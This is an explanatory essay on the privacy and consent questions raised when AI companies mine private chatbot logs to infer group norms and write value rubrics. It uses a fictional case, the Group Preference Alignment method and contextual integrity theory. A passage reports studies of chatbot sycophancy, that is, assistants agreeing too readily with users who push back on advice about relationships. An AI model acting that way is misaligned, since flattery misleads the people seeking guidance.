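# Privacy and consent when private conversations are used to set the values of AI models

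## Conversation logs, value specifications and the privacy question

AI companies store the conversations that people have with their chatbots. These conversation logs contain what the user and the assistant wrote, along with metadata such as the time and a rough location. Language models can process millions of logs, infer what different kinds of users want, and write rules that steer a model's later behaviour. This practice raises questions about the privacy of personal communication and about whose values an AI system should follow.

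A fictional case can test each of them. Dana grew up in a strict religious community and is about to leave it. Late one evening she asks a chatbot how to tell her parents. Over two hours she describes the community's rules on marriage, an elder who has threatened to cut her off, and a younger brother who still lives at home and secretly passes her letters. She asks the chatbot to keep all this between them. When it suggests that she lean on her family, she answers sharply that her family is the problem.

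Some months later, the company behind the chatbot has a language model read a large sample of logs. The model groups Dana's chat with several hundred others under the label "users from religious minorities". It notes that many of these users reacted badly to advice about relatives, and proposes a rule that the assistant should not assume family is a source of support when speaking to users from religious minorities. The company adopts the rule, which does not name Dana. The next person it affects may be a devout user with a warm family and no thought of leaving, who wonders why the assistant is so cautious about her parents.

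Dana might well approve, since the rule would have spared her a bad answer. The case as a whole is hypothetical, and no company is known to work this way, but some of its steps are much closer to reality than others.

### What the logs contain

A log can hold much more than typed questions and answers. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), a public statement against the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, lists files, credentials, memories, searches and payment information among the things people entrust to the company. Memories are short notes a chatbot keeps about a user and uses in later sessions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found 2,050 of them in the histories of ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under the European right of access and donated it to research. Logs also include images. In *Humans Are Reading Copilot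 Prompts*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors review pictures that users upload to Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from a little over a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labelled all 1.24 million user messages and flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits 19%, and mood, personality and mental state 12%. Religion made up only 3% and family life and relationships 4%, but that still amounts to nearly 13,000 messages touching on religion and 17,000 on family.

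*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which also drew on donated histories, found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of conversation turns. The similarity between 34.5% and 35% is a coincidence, because the first is a share of messages, the second is a share of conversations, and the volunteers differed. Personal data was common by both measures, especially where people are most exposed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found it in more than half of the conversations about mental health.

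Much of what Dana typed was about other people. Her brother has never used the chatbot and does not know that a company holds a description of his letters. Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, because how much is known about one person depends on what others disclose. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that participants gave away details about friends and relatives who did not know about it.

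Users of ordinary chatbots also share other people's private information. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot and agreed to share their data. Users pasted in private emails and text messages word for word. One wanted help with a recommendation letter that gave a student's mark, and another wrote about parents who were divorcing. The researchers could not determine how often users quote other people's messages. They had GPT-4 label such conversations, but dropped the category after checking a sample by hand and finding that fewer than 70% of the labels were right. Their best-known figure, that over 70% of queries contained some detectable identifier, does not measure this either, because the detector also picked up organisations and the names of fictional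 characters.

### Value specifications and how they steer a model

A value specification is a written statement of how a model should behave. The shortest kind is a rubric, a list of plain-language criteria that a developer can use to prompt, train or grade a model. In a rubric for programming questions, one criterion might be that novices want every step explained and experts want only the fix. The rule about religious minorities would be one line in a rubric.

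Documents at the other end of the scale cover everything a company's models do. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's Model Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can, and "decision rubrics", which list the considerations to weigh in grey areas. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of 29 October 2026, which arranges this guidance around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care over the people its work affects. Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution for its model Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026 to explain the reasons for each value at length. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority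 on how Claude should behave.

Both companies describe where the content comes from. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and OpenAI says revisions usually follow public feedback, problems noticed in development and testing, policy changes, or new products. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Neither account mentions searching logs for the norms of particular groups.

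The October Spec comes close to this subject. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants, and new defaults on following relevant social norms. The subsection deals with using a person's own context to understand that person. The defaults on social norms are more open-ended. To follow them, a model needs information about which norms hold for whom, and conversation logs would be one source.

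Steering means changing a model's behaviour to follow a specification, either by prompt or by training. To steer by prompt, the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds the rule to the text it reads before answering. This text is typically a system prompt, a standing set of instructions for every conversation. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that AI labs have long used system prompts to set a model's tone and general behaviour, and that a constitution goes further because it is used in training.

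Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic explains that Claude uses the constitution to write synthetic training data for later models: conversations where the constitution is relevant, replies in line with it, and rankings of possible replies. If the company came to regret the rule that Dana's chat helped to shape, it could delete the rule from a prompt in a minute, but removing its influence from the weights would take further training.

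### Training on text, measuring usage and inferring norms

The same log can serve quite different purposes, and a promise about one of them says little about the rest.

The most familiar use of conversation logs is to train a model on their text, and the model may memorise passages from them. *WildChat* (2024) did this openly. It released a million conversations, with scrambled IP addresses and locations no finer than a state, and used them to fine-tune chatbots (train existing models further).

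Companies also add human judgements to the text. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show how OpenAI contractors work through real ChatGPT prompts, including whole conversations. They summarise what the user seems to want and rate several possible replies. The contractors see no usernames, but some prompts come with a summary of the user's memories, which may show where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, as Dana did. OpenAI told Cox that a filter model removes personal information before the contractors see anything, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

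Measuring usage produces statistics about what people do with a service. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents an Anthropic tool in which Claude reads conversations and reports patterns across millions of them, so that no employee has to read the raw text. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used it. A researcher writes a question, and Claude answers it for each of roughly 250,000 conversations. The researcher sees only categories and percentages, so Dana's chat, if included, would add one to a count. A Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

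Norm inference uses what users do to work out how a model ought to treat them. It produces a group norm, which is a preference or standard attributed to a set of users, and the developer then writes that norm into a specification. *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on WildChat and on logs from Microsoft Copilot. The researchers used language models to identify signs that users were pleased or annoyed, infer what each user had wanted, compare groups, and turn the larger differences into rubrics. They then steered models with the rubrics, both by prompting and by fine-tuning, and the steered models beat every alternative they tried. The judges were language models playing users, so the result is weaker evidence about what actual members of a group would prefer.

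The groups in these experiments were experts and novices, but Mondal and colleagues describe the method as general, and their examples of group differences include Japanese and American tastes in stories. Using it for religious groups would be a new application of an existing technique. When the researchers steer by prompt, the system first infers which group the user belongs to and then fetches the matching rubric. Applying the rule from Dana's case this way would have the awkward side effect of requiring a chatbot to guess each user's religion before deciding how to speak to them.

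The company practice closest to setting values from private conversations began as measurement. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user, in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships, which had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It identified how users push back against Claude, built synthetic scenarios from those patterns, and trained new models on them, with a separate instance of Claude grading the answers against the constitution.

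The next model, Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as its predecessor in relationship guidance. Anthropic cautions that it cannot say how much of the drop came from the new data, because many other things changed between the two models. Even so, private conversations supplied the patterns for the synthetic scenarios used in training. Anthropic had already written the standard into the constitution and used the logs to find where Claude fell short of it, whereas in Dana's case the standard itself comes from the logs.

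The usual assurances therefore do not cover Dana's case. A company can keep her words out of its training data and publish no statistics about small groups, yet still let her chat influence how its model responds to everyone it classifies as similar to her.

### Privacy as appropriate flow, and as law

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. Settings such as medicine, family and worship have their own norms about who may tell what to whom, and a flow respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. A full description of a flow names five things: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass,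 such as consent or confidentiality). A priest who hears a confession on condition of silence breaks the norm by repeating it to a newspaper, even if every word is accurate. When Dana writes to the chatbot, she and her brother are data subjects, she is the sender, the company is the recipient, and the information concerns faith and family. The transmission principle is uncertain, though she probably assumed that the company would use her words to answer her.

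Surveys and interviews can partly show what users would accept. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), over 80% of respondents regarded chat data as sensitive, more so than the contents of emails and less so than a phone call. On average, they disagreed that their chats would stay private. People can expect their information to be shared and still think it wrong, so low expectations of privacy are poor evidence of consent.

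*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It asked interviewees about secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they gave it for. Five found it more acceptable when the company did not tie the data to their identity and the use served a collective purpose. One saw a benefit in disabled people talking to chatbots, because it could challenge the stereotypes in the data. Five people are too few to establish a norm, but their answers make it easier to believe that Dana would approve of her rule.

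European data protection law starts from different concepts. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process data, here the chatbot company. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, which includes Dana's log and what it reveals about her brother. The controller must specify a purpose when it collects the data, and the principle of purpose limitation forbids it to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. It also needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract with the person, or its own legitimate interests. Dana may have accepted the company's terms when she opened her account, but her brother has not accepted any.

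This case raises four questions. Was it appropriate to use what Dana wrote while seeking help to help write a rule? Was it lawful? Could someone with access to the rule, or to the summaries behind it, work out that Dana or her brother was among the people it came from? Can the rule wrong religious minorities as a group even if every member stays anonymous?

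## How conversation logs become rubrics for groups

Researchers have documented in detail the step in Dana's case where a model reads many chats and writes down what a certain kind of user wants. Mondal and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, presented their method, Group Preference Alignment, at a language-processing conference in November 2025. They published the pseudocode and the prompts, so readers can follow a single chat to a line in a rubric.

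### From a chat to a rubric line

The method needs each conversation labeled with the user's intent and the user's group. Intent covers both the subject and the task, such as debugging code or continuing a story. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o read each conversation and rate the user's expertise as novice, intermediate, expert or unknown. They sorted users by country using the location in the metadata. In the first version of their paper, Mondal and colleagues add that a developer who lacks two contrasting groups can compare one group with the whole population. That would suit a label like "users from religious minorities", which has no obvious opposite.

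GPT-4o then looks for signs that a reply pleased or displeased the user, such as a thumbs-up, a thank-you or an irritated correction. The method skips replies that drew no such reaction. For each of the rest, a model writes an explanation of what the user was trying to do, what they expected from the chatbot, and why they were happy or frustrated. Each explanation describes one person at one moment. The later steps work from these explanations and no longer need the chats.

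The researchers sort the explanations by intent and group, then divide each set into small batches. A model compares a batch from one group with a batch from the other, lists the aspects on which they differ, and rates each difference from 1 (none observed) to 5 (stark). It repeats this for every such pair of batches, revising the list as it goes. The researchers then keep the aspects that score above a threshold. If none does, the rubric stays empty, meaning the two groups want the same thing and the chatbot has no reason to treat them differently.

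In plain notation, let G and G′ be the two groups, k an intent, m the batch size and ℓ the threshold.

1. For every turn j at which the user reacted, set J = +1 if they were pleased and J = −1 if they were not. The model writes an explanation E = Explain(conversation up to j, J).
2. For each intent k, collect the explanations in two sets, E(G, k) and E(G′, k), and split each set into batches of size m.
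3. Start with an empty list of aspects A. For each pair of batches, a from G and b from G′, update (A, r) = Compare(a, b, A), where r(x) is the rating of aspect x.
4. Return the rubric R(k) = {x in A : r(x) > ℓ}.

The third step takes p × q comparisons for p batches from one group and q from the other, so doubling the data from both groups quadruples the number of comparisons.

A model assigns the rating r by impression, without counting how many users held a preference. The procedure also has no aggregation threshold, meaning a minimum number of users or conversations that a group must contain before anything about it is released. In principle, one vivid complaint could end up in the rubric if the model judged the contrast stark enough. Mondal and colleagues list groups of a single person among the cases they would like to test.

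They had little evidence for the cut-off they chose. One of the researchers compared customised and ordinary answers to ten programming prompts. Moderate thresholds of 3 or 4 gave the right decision for all ten, while customising every answer was right for only seven. The reported figures are also the reverse of what the rule in step 4 would produce, because the highest threshold triggers the most customisation.

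The paper's example shows how much detail is lost. A programmer complains that a Python script reports a missing dictionary key, although the key is there. The chatbot explains the error and suggests checking that the key exists, but the programmer replies that they have already checked and even printed the keys. GPT-4o would label this exchange debugging, expert and dissatisfied, and would explain that the user wanted more than the obvious suggestions. A novice whose C++ program keeps crashing gets equally generic advice and is also dissatisfied. Comparing the batches yields aspects such as "technical depth" and "step-by-step guidance". When another novice asks for help with Docker, a tool for packaging software, the chatbot receives the instruction "Use basic explanations and give step-by-step guidance", which mentions neither the Python script nor the C++ program.

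Dana's chat could be processed the same way. Her sharp answer about her family would count as dissatisfaction, and the model would have to explain it. It might write that she expected advice that did not depend on relatives, because an elder had threatened to cut her off and her brother was passing letters in secret. The researchers' published prompts do not tell the model to leave out names or other personal details. The finished rubric might contain only a general line about relatives, but the company would also have created a file explaining each time a user was pleased or annoyed.

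### Two ways of using a rubric

The simpler use, which the researchers call GPA-CT (for context tuning), is to insert the rubric lines for the user's group and intent into the prompt as rules for the model to follow.

The other use, GPA-FT, fine-tunes a separate model for each group. Fine-tuning of this kind needs pairs of answers to the same message, one better and one worse, and logs rarely contain such pairs. The researchers therefore generate the missing half. If a novice liked the chatbot's answer, a model writes a second answer that follows the experts' preferences, and the researchers count that one as worse. If the novice disliked the original, the model writes a replacement that follows the novices' preferences, and this one counts as better. Training then increases the quantity

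log [ e^f(A⁺) / (e^f(A⁺) + e^f(A⁻)) ],

where A⁺ is the better answer, A⁻ the worse one, and f the score that the model in training gives to an answer in that conversation. The fraction approaches 1 as the better answer pulls ahead.

This procedure assumes that each group will dislike what suits the other. A novice who would have been just as happy with the expert version is still recorded in the training data as disliking it, so fine-tuning may make the model respond to the two groups more differently than the logs justify.

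The word "synthetic" can also mislead, because only one answer in each pair is synthetic. The other answer and the conversation leading up to it, including everything the user typed, come from the log. If Dana's chat went through GPA-FT, her own words would be in the training set. In its work on sycophancy, Anthropic instead built whole scenarios from patterns it had found in real chats.

According to the first version of the paper, fine-tuning is suitable for smaller models that respond poorly to instructions and for services that need fast answers, while prompting avoids the cost of training and adapts to a new group immediately.

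### What the experiments found

For programming, Mondal and colleagues used 8,000 conversations from Microsoft Copilot and 8,200 from WildChat. The expertise classifier labeled most of the Copilot conversations as novice (5,800, against 2,200 expert) and most of the WildChat ones as expert (6,000, against 2,000 novice). One of the researchers checked 100 conversations by hand and largely agreed with the labels. For creative writing, they used only WildChat, with 8,000 conversations from the United States and 800 from China. They held back a tenth of each dataset for testing.

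The main test compared steered and unsteered versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o picked the one that a member of the group would prefer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the steered version won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Group and task | Rubric in the prompt (won / lost) | Fine-tuned model (won / lost) |
| --- | --- | --- |
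| Novices, programming | 65.8 / 25.0 | 71.3 / 25.9 |
| Experts, programming | 57.1 / 42.0 | 53.2 / 40.6 |
| US users, writing | 45.5 / 53.5 | 55.0 / 26.5 |
| Chinese users, writing | 58.5 / 23.9 | 55.2 / 20.8 |

The steered models usually won. But for American writers, GPT-4o judged the answers slightly worse with the rubric in the prompt. The same happened for expert programmers when the researchers repeated the Copilot test with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The rubric prompt won 45% of comparisons and lost 54%. Llama and Gemma were modest models in 2025 and are now well behind the best models, so the results cannot show how much a rubric would help a current chatbot.

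Mondal and colleagues think the gains were smaller for experts and Americans because ordinary models already lean towards expert and Western tastes. The gap between novices and experts fits this explanation. The evidence on countries is more mixed, since fine-tuning won about 55% of comparisons for both country groups.

Another comparison bears more directly on privacy because it tests whether the logs are needed at all. The researchers asked the model to predict what a given group would expect, without showing it any conversations, and used its guess as the rubric. Rubrics from logs did better in most cases. Added to the prompt, they beat the guesses by 56% to 37% for novices, 67% to 31% for Americans and 52% to 32% for Chinese users. The exception was the model fine-tuned for Chinese users, which lost to the guess by 55% to 28%. The researchers attribute such failures to a shortage of data,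 and 800 conversations is not much for fine-tuning. Prompting needed less data, and in programming its win rate levelled off at around a thousand training examples. A company would therefore not need millions of private chats to write a rubric this way, and a thousand volunteers might be enough.

All these figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4o filled so many roles in the experiment. It labelled users' expertise, detected whether they were pleased, wrote the rubrics, and then judged the results while playing the role of a group member. If GPT-4o is wrong about what Chinese readers enjoy, the same error could enter the rubric and then lead GPT-4o to score the results highly.

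One test did draw on actual complaints. It compared the steered and unsteered models on cases where a reply had annoyed a real user, and the steered model won 70% of the time. But the judge's instructions were to pick whichever answer was very different from the annoying reply, so a win doesn't show that the answer was good.

The human evaluation was small. Two people from India and two from the United States rated answers in 40 writing conversations. Two novice and four expert programmers, recruited from introductory university courses and doctoral programmes, rated 30 interactions. GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings most often for novices (81%) and least often for Americans (69%). Nobody from China took part, so the only evidence that Chinese users would like the Chinese rubric comes from a language model.

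The text of that rubric is a further reason for caution. The researchers compared the United States with China, yet several lines describe "Western" and "Eastern" users. Eastern users supposedly want clear, brief communication where Western users want vivid personal engagement, and they expect more imaginative and action-packed stories. A separate comparison with India produced almost the same line about stories for Indian users. Perhaps Chinese and Indian users really do share this taste. The model may also have fallen back on a general contrast between Americans and everyone else, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that. (Rubrics from one country did worse when the researchers applied them to another, so they did capture some differences.)

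### Consent in the research

The paper's appendix includes a consent form for the programmers who took part in the human evaluation. It told them that participation was voluntary, that they could withdraw at any time, and that the researchers would record their answers anonymously. Their task was to spend 20 to 25 minutes choosing between answers to questions such as "What is a loop in Python?"

Mondal and colleagues do not discuss the consent or privacy of the people whose conversations supplied the preferences. Their stated limitations are the computing required, tastes that change over time, and untested fields such as law and medicine.

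The paper does not describe what the Copilot users had agreed to. WildChat's users opted in, between April 2023 and May 2024 according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which analyses the same collection. But they probably did not expect anyone to group them by country and write rules about each country's taste in stories.

### Other ways to infer norms

Researchers tried to extract norms from dialogue before chatbot logs were widely available. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 read conversations in five-line passages and propose a social norm for each passage. The model then judged whether the norm was correct and whether the dialogue was relevant to it, and the researchers discarded norms that scored poorly. Group Preference Alignment has no equivalent step for checking a finished rubric line against the chats it was drawn from.

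Fung and colleagues say that privacy concerns make real conversations hard to obtain on a large scale. Most of their English dialogue therefore came from television, while their Chinese material included text messages and phone calls from an existing research collection. They produced a library of over 20,000 norms from these sources. One norm, about Pakistani couples who do not meet until their wedding day, came from *Citizen Khan*, a sitcom about a family in Britain. People who knew both cultures in a pair could tell which one a norm described about 80% of the time, but a familiar stereotype would be as easy to match to its culture as a true norm.

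A year later, *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) argued for inferring a group's norms because a constitution can reflect the biases of the people who write it. The paper proposed an assistant with a single fixed principle, to find out the group's norms and follow them. In the test, copies of GPT-4 simulated people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Each player followed a hidden policy, such as selfishness or altruism. The assistant saw how the games went and rewrote its own policy to fit.

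When all the players shared a policy, the assistant matched their offers after one revision. In groups of 80% selfish and 20% altruistic players, it became selfish in about 80% of the simulations and altruistic in the rest. It adopted one policy each time, so it ignored part of the group in every simulation. Dana's label, "users from religious minorities", would have the same problem because it covers both people who are leaving their communities and people who are happy in them.

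The assistant also generalised poorly. After learning to be selfish with dollars, it drifted back towards its initial altruism when the game switched to grams of medicine. It also learned more slowly when altruistic players were rude. Other methods that infer what people want from how they sound may have the same problem.

Newer models are better at picking up unstated rules, though not reliably so. For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote 38 artificial group chats, each with a hidden norm. In one kind of group, for example, friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. Only two or three of the roughly 27 messages in a chat demonstrate the norm, and the model has to write the next message. Across eight models, the average success rate was 33% with an ordinary prompt and 46% with a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern. With the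 hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84%, Claude Fable 5 scored 82%, and GPT-5.5 scored only 37%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, so it could have favoured its own answers. But a second judge from another company produced the same broad pattern, and a human check confirmed 85 of 100 verdicts. The best models could therefore infer a group's norm from a handful of messages, at least in invented chats. Winiarek and colleagues hope to add natural conversations "where consent and privacy allow it".

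Several recent methods turn user behaviour or preference data into standards for a model without sorting people into groups. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), language models read a sample of real conversations and records of coding agents at work, and suggested what distinguished the successful ones. Human experts then merged, split and reworded the suggestions into 24 features, including signs of user frustration and requests to undo the agent's work. The experts therefore had a say in the wording, which Group Preference Alignment leaves to the model. In the more automatic approach of *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a model drafts criteria from individual examples and an algorithm selects a compact set. The paper describes details from particular examples as useful anchors for the model that does the judging, but those details could be a privacy risk if the examples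 were private chats.

Other researchers use conversations without writing a rubric. *WildReward* (2026) sorts the reactions of WildChat users into five levels of satisfaction and uses them to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains directly on conversations and on users' long-term histories, and leaves privacy-preserving personalisation to future work. Neither method produces a rubric that outsiders can read and dispute, as they can with the flawed line about "Eastern" users.

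Methods that learn from users' reactions also need a way to interpret dissatisfaction. *WildReward* notes that people often respond badly when a model is right to refuse a request, which makes their reaction a poor guide to the quality of the answer. Anthropic found a related problem in its study of personal guidance. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, against an average of 15% on other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic concluded that Claude should keep to its position more often. Group Preference Alignment would have classed much of the same pushback as dissatisfaction and looked for the preference behind it. Dana was right to object to the advice about her family, but the logs would look very similar for a user who just wants to hear that her partner is to blame.

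### Whether companies write specifications from logs

In principle, a method that can write a rubric could also help to write a constitution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats both as sets of criteria, R, at different levels of detail. A constitution corresponds to P(R), the criteria that apply before anyone knows what the model will face. A rubric for a field D is P(R | D), and a rubric for a single prompt x is P(R | x). A rubric for a group G would fit the same scheme as P(R | G).

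Researchers have also drawn principles from statements people made for that purpose. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) starts from short constitutions that members of the public wrote, and uses a model to split each one into separate principles. Those people knew they were describing how an AI should behave, whereas Dana was asking for help.

As far as is known, Anthropic and OpenAI drew their first specifications from sources other than conversation logs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic took the principles in its 2023 constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI (2024) says it based the first draft of its Model Spec on existing internal documentation and on its research and experience in designing model behaviour.

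OpenAI's later statements allow for more ways that logs could influence the Spec. In its 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI writes that the document has changed as the company learned about "user preferences and needs" and from real-world deployment, but it doesn't say how it learned these things. It also writes that much of the drafting involves translating existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into shorter, simpler text. If any of that work relied on logs, the logs could influence the Spec even if nobody consulted them to write it.

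OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the closest documented link between private conversations and rubrics. The company wanted ChatGPT to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence. It used "data from real-world conversations", along with tests and user research, to learn where the risks arose. As part of the same process, it wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it calls taxonomies. These are in effect value specifications. More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing model answers, rating responses or advising on the approach.

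In the same announcement, OpenAI reported changes to the Model Spec, including clearer wording that the model should support users' real-world relationships. It presented these as longstanding goals that it was now spelling out, and did not say that the goals came from logs. This wording shows why a company might want group norms, since encouraging a distressed person to turn to friends and family is sensible advice for most users, although it went wrong for Dana.

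Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its accounts of these specifications that it reads logs to find the norms of particular groups and add them. The companies might still do so, since the accounts are not complete records of how they work. Microsoft supplied the Copilot logs and several of the researchers for Group Preference Alignment, but the paper does not say whether any version of Copilot uses the rubrics. It is unclear whether Google or Meta uses logs in this way.

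## Judging each information flow by contextual integrity

Many people object when cameras and databases record where they are, even on a busy street where they can't hide it. Theories that equate privacy with secrecy have trouble explaining why. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) defended the objection, arguing that anyone who gathers information must do so in a way that suits the setting, and anyone who passes it on must follow that setting's norms of distribution. She built on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divided social life into spheres that each distribute goods by their own principles.

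Nissenbaum developed this into a full theory in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Besides its norms, each context has purposes, such as curing illness in healthcare. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she admits that she had not stressed these purposes enough and says they define what a context is.

Her procedure for judging a new practice, the contextual integrity heuristic, has two stages. In the first, the analyst describes the flow using the five parameters and compares it with the settled norms for that kind of information. If the flow departs from those norms, the analyst treats it as a prima facie violation, which is suspect until someone justifies it. In the second, the analyst compares the old and new practices on three levels: the interests of the people affected, moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the context.

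Medical confidentiality shows what the last level adds. Patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient's interests. The same reasoning can also justify disclosure the patient doesn't want. Doctors may have to report an infectious disease to health officials because the report helps stop the disease spreading.

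### Five flows in Dana's case

To apply the heuristic to Dana's case, an analyst has to split the process into separate flows. There are at least five between her message and the answer the devout user receives.

| Flow | Data subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User to assistant | Dana, her brother, the elder | Dana | The company, as provider of the assistant | Her account of faith, family and the secret letters | Use it to answer her; she asks for confidence |
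| Log to labelling model | The same people | The company, as keeper of the logs | The company, as analyst, through a model | The full log, then a group label and a reason for her annoyance | The company's terms |
| Labelled preference to rubric | "Users from religious minorities" | The labelling model | The model that drafts the rule | Reactions of several hundred users, then a group norm | The company's cut-off for a notable difference |
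| Rubric to developers | The same group | The drafting model | Employees who decide how the assistant behaves | One line of advice, perhaps with summaries behind it | Internal access rules |
| Steered model to other users | The group, and the devout user | The company, through the assistant | The devout user | A cautious answer that reflects a guess about her | None that she knows of |

The same company holds the information in almost every row, but Nissenbaum defines senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act, so telling a doctor something is a different flow from telling the same person as a neighbour. The company acts in one capacity when it answers Dana's question and in another when it decides how its model should treat religious minorities. Using her conversation for that decision is therefore a flow to a new recipient, even though the information stays within one legal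 entity until the rule reaches other users.

A more direct solution would be to add a sixth parameter for use. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged this because American privacy rules for health and finance often refer to use. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded, because a company can obtain another company's data by buying that company, even where the rules forbid it to receive the data directly. A use parameter would also make it easy to state what changed in Dana's case, where the company has the same log as before but is using it for something else.

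The type of information changes at every step, and by the time the rule reaches the developers, it may contain nothing about Dana. The theory deals with personal information, so it is harder to apply to a sentence about religious minorities, which is not about any one person (the group's interests raise separate questions). It becomes easier to apply again in the last row, because the assistant has to infer that the devout user belongs to a religious minority in order to use the rule. This is new information about a different person, who may only have asked for help with a difficult conversation.

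The transmission principle changes most sharply when the labelling model reads the log. Dana asked the chatbot to keep the matter between them, but the company now relies on its general terms. At the drafting stage, the only condition left may be a number that no user set or knows about, such as the cut-off in the method of Mondal and colleagues. Dana's brother is even worse off, because he gave his letters to his sister on the strict understanding that nobody else would find out.

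*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applied the five parameters to language models. It argues that training a public model on data people didn't intend to make that public violates the expectations they had when they shared it. This objection would be strongest if the company fine-tuned a model on Dana's own words, because the model might repeat them. It is weaker against a one-line rule that contains none of her words, so an objection to the rule has to be about what the company inferred from them.

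### Inferences up the data food chain

Nissenbaum compares inference to a food chain, in which higher-order data feeds on lower-order data. In the 1980s, the US government could match a list of welfare recipients against a list of federal employees to find people committing fraud, although neither list mentioned fraud. She also retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party remarks that the first person whose confession he heard was a murderer. Another guest then announces that he was the first person to confess to the priest, so anyone who heard both remarks can infer that he is the murderer.

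Nissenbaum rejects the reasoning, often used by companies, that if they obtained the lower-order data legitimately, they may infer whatever they can from it and treat the result under the same rules. She argues that the moral standing of a product doesn't come from its ingredients. Farmers could freely buy ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but nobody would defend a fertiliser bomb on the ground that its components were harmless. Sometimes the harm a product does leads to restrictions on its ingredients as well. After several bombings, US officials proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of the fertiliser to register.

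She argues that each flow of inferred data needs its own evaluation, not that the strictest rule always applies at every level. The quality of an inference does not by itself make the flow appropriate. For example, correctly inferring from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant does not give a department store the right to know.

Nissenbaum's argument applies to values inferred from ordinary requests. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dessert without gelatine and, a few weeks later, for a polite way to tell her manager that she can't work on Friday evenings. Few people would mind if the company kept either request, but together they suggest that she may be an observant Jew. If she then reacts coolly to a suggestion about a Christmas party, a model might infer how people of her faith want an assistant to treat holidays. She never stated her religion or her view of holidays, and under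 Nissenbaum's argument the company could not treat either as just part of a recipe request.

Inferred categories also differ in how much they meant before anyone inferred them from data. Nissenbaum contrasts heart disease, a known condition that doctors can predict from weight, blood pressure and habits, with "rural everlasting", a label that data brokers invented for marketing and applied to older, less educated rural people with little money. She sees little reason to distinguish sharply between them for privacy purposes, since both are used to sort people for different treatment.

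A rule about religious minorities combines the two. Religion is an established category, and a company could in principle ask users whether it had guessed their religion correctly. But "religious minorities who do not want advice about relatives" resembles "rural everlasting", because the group did not exist until a model compared several hundred chats. The only evidence for the group is the behaviour the model constructed it from, which makes errors harder to notice.

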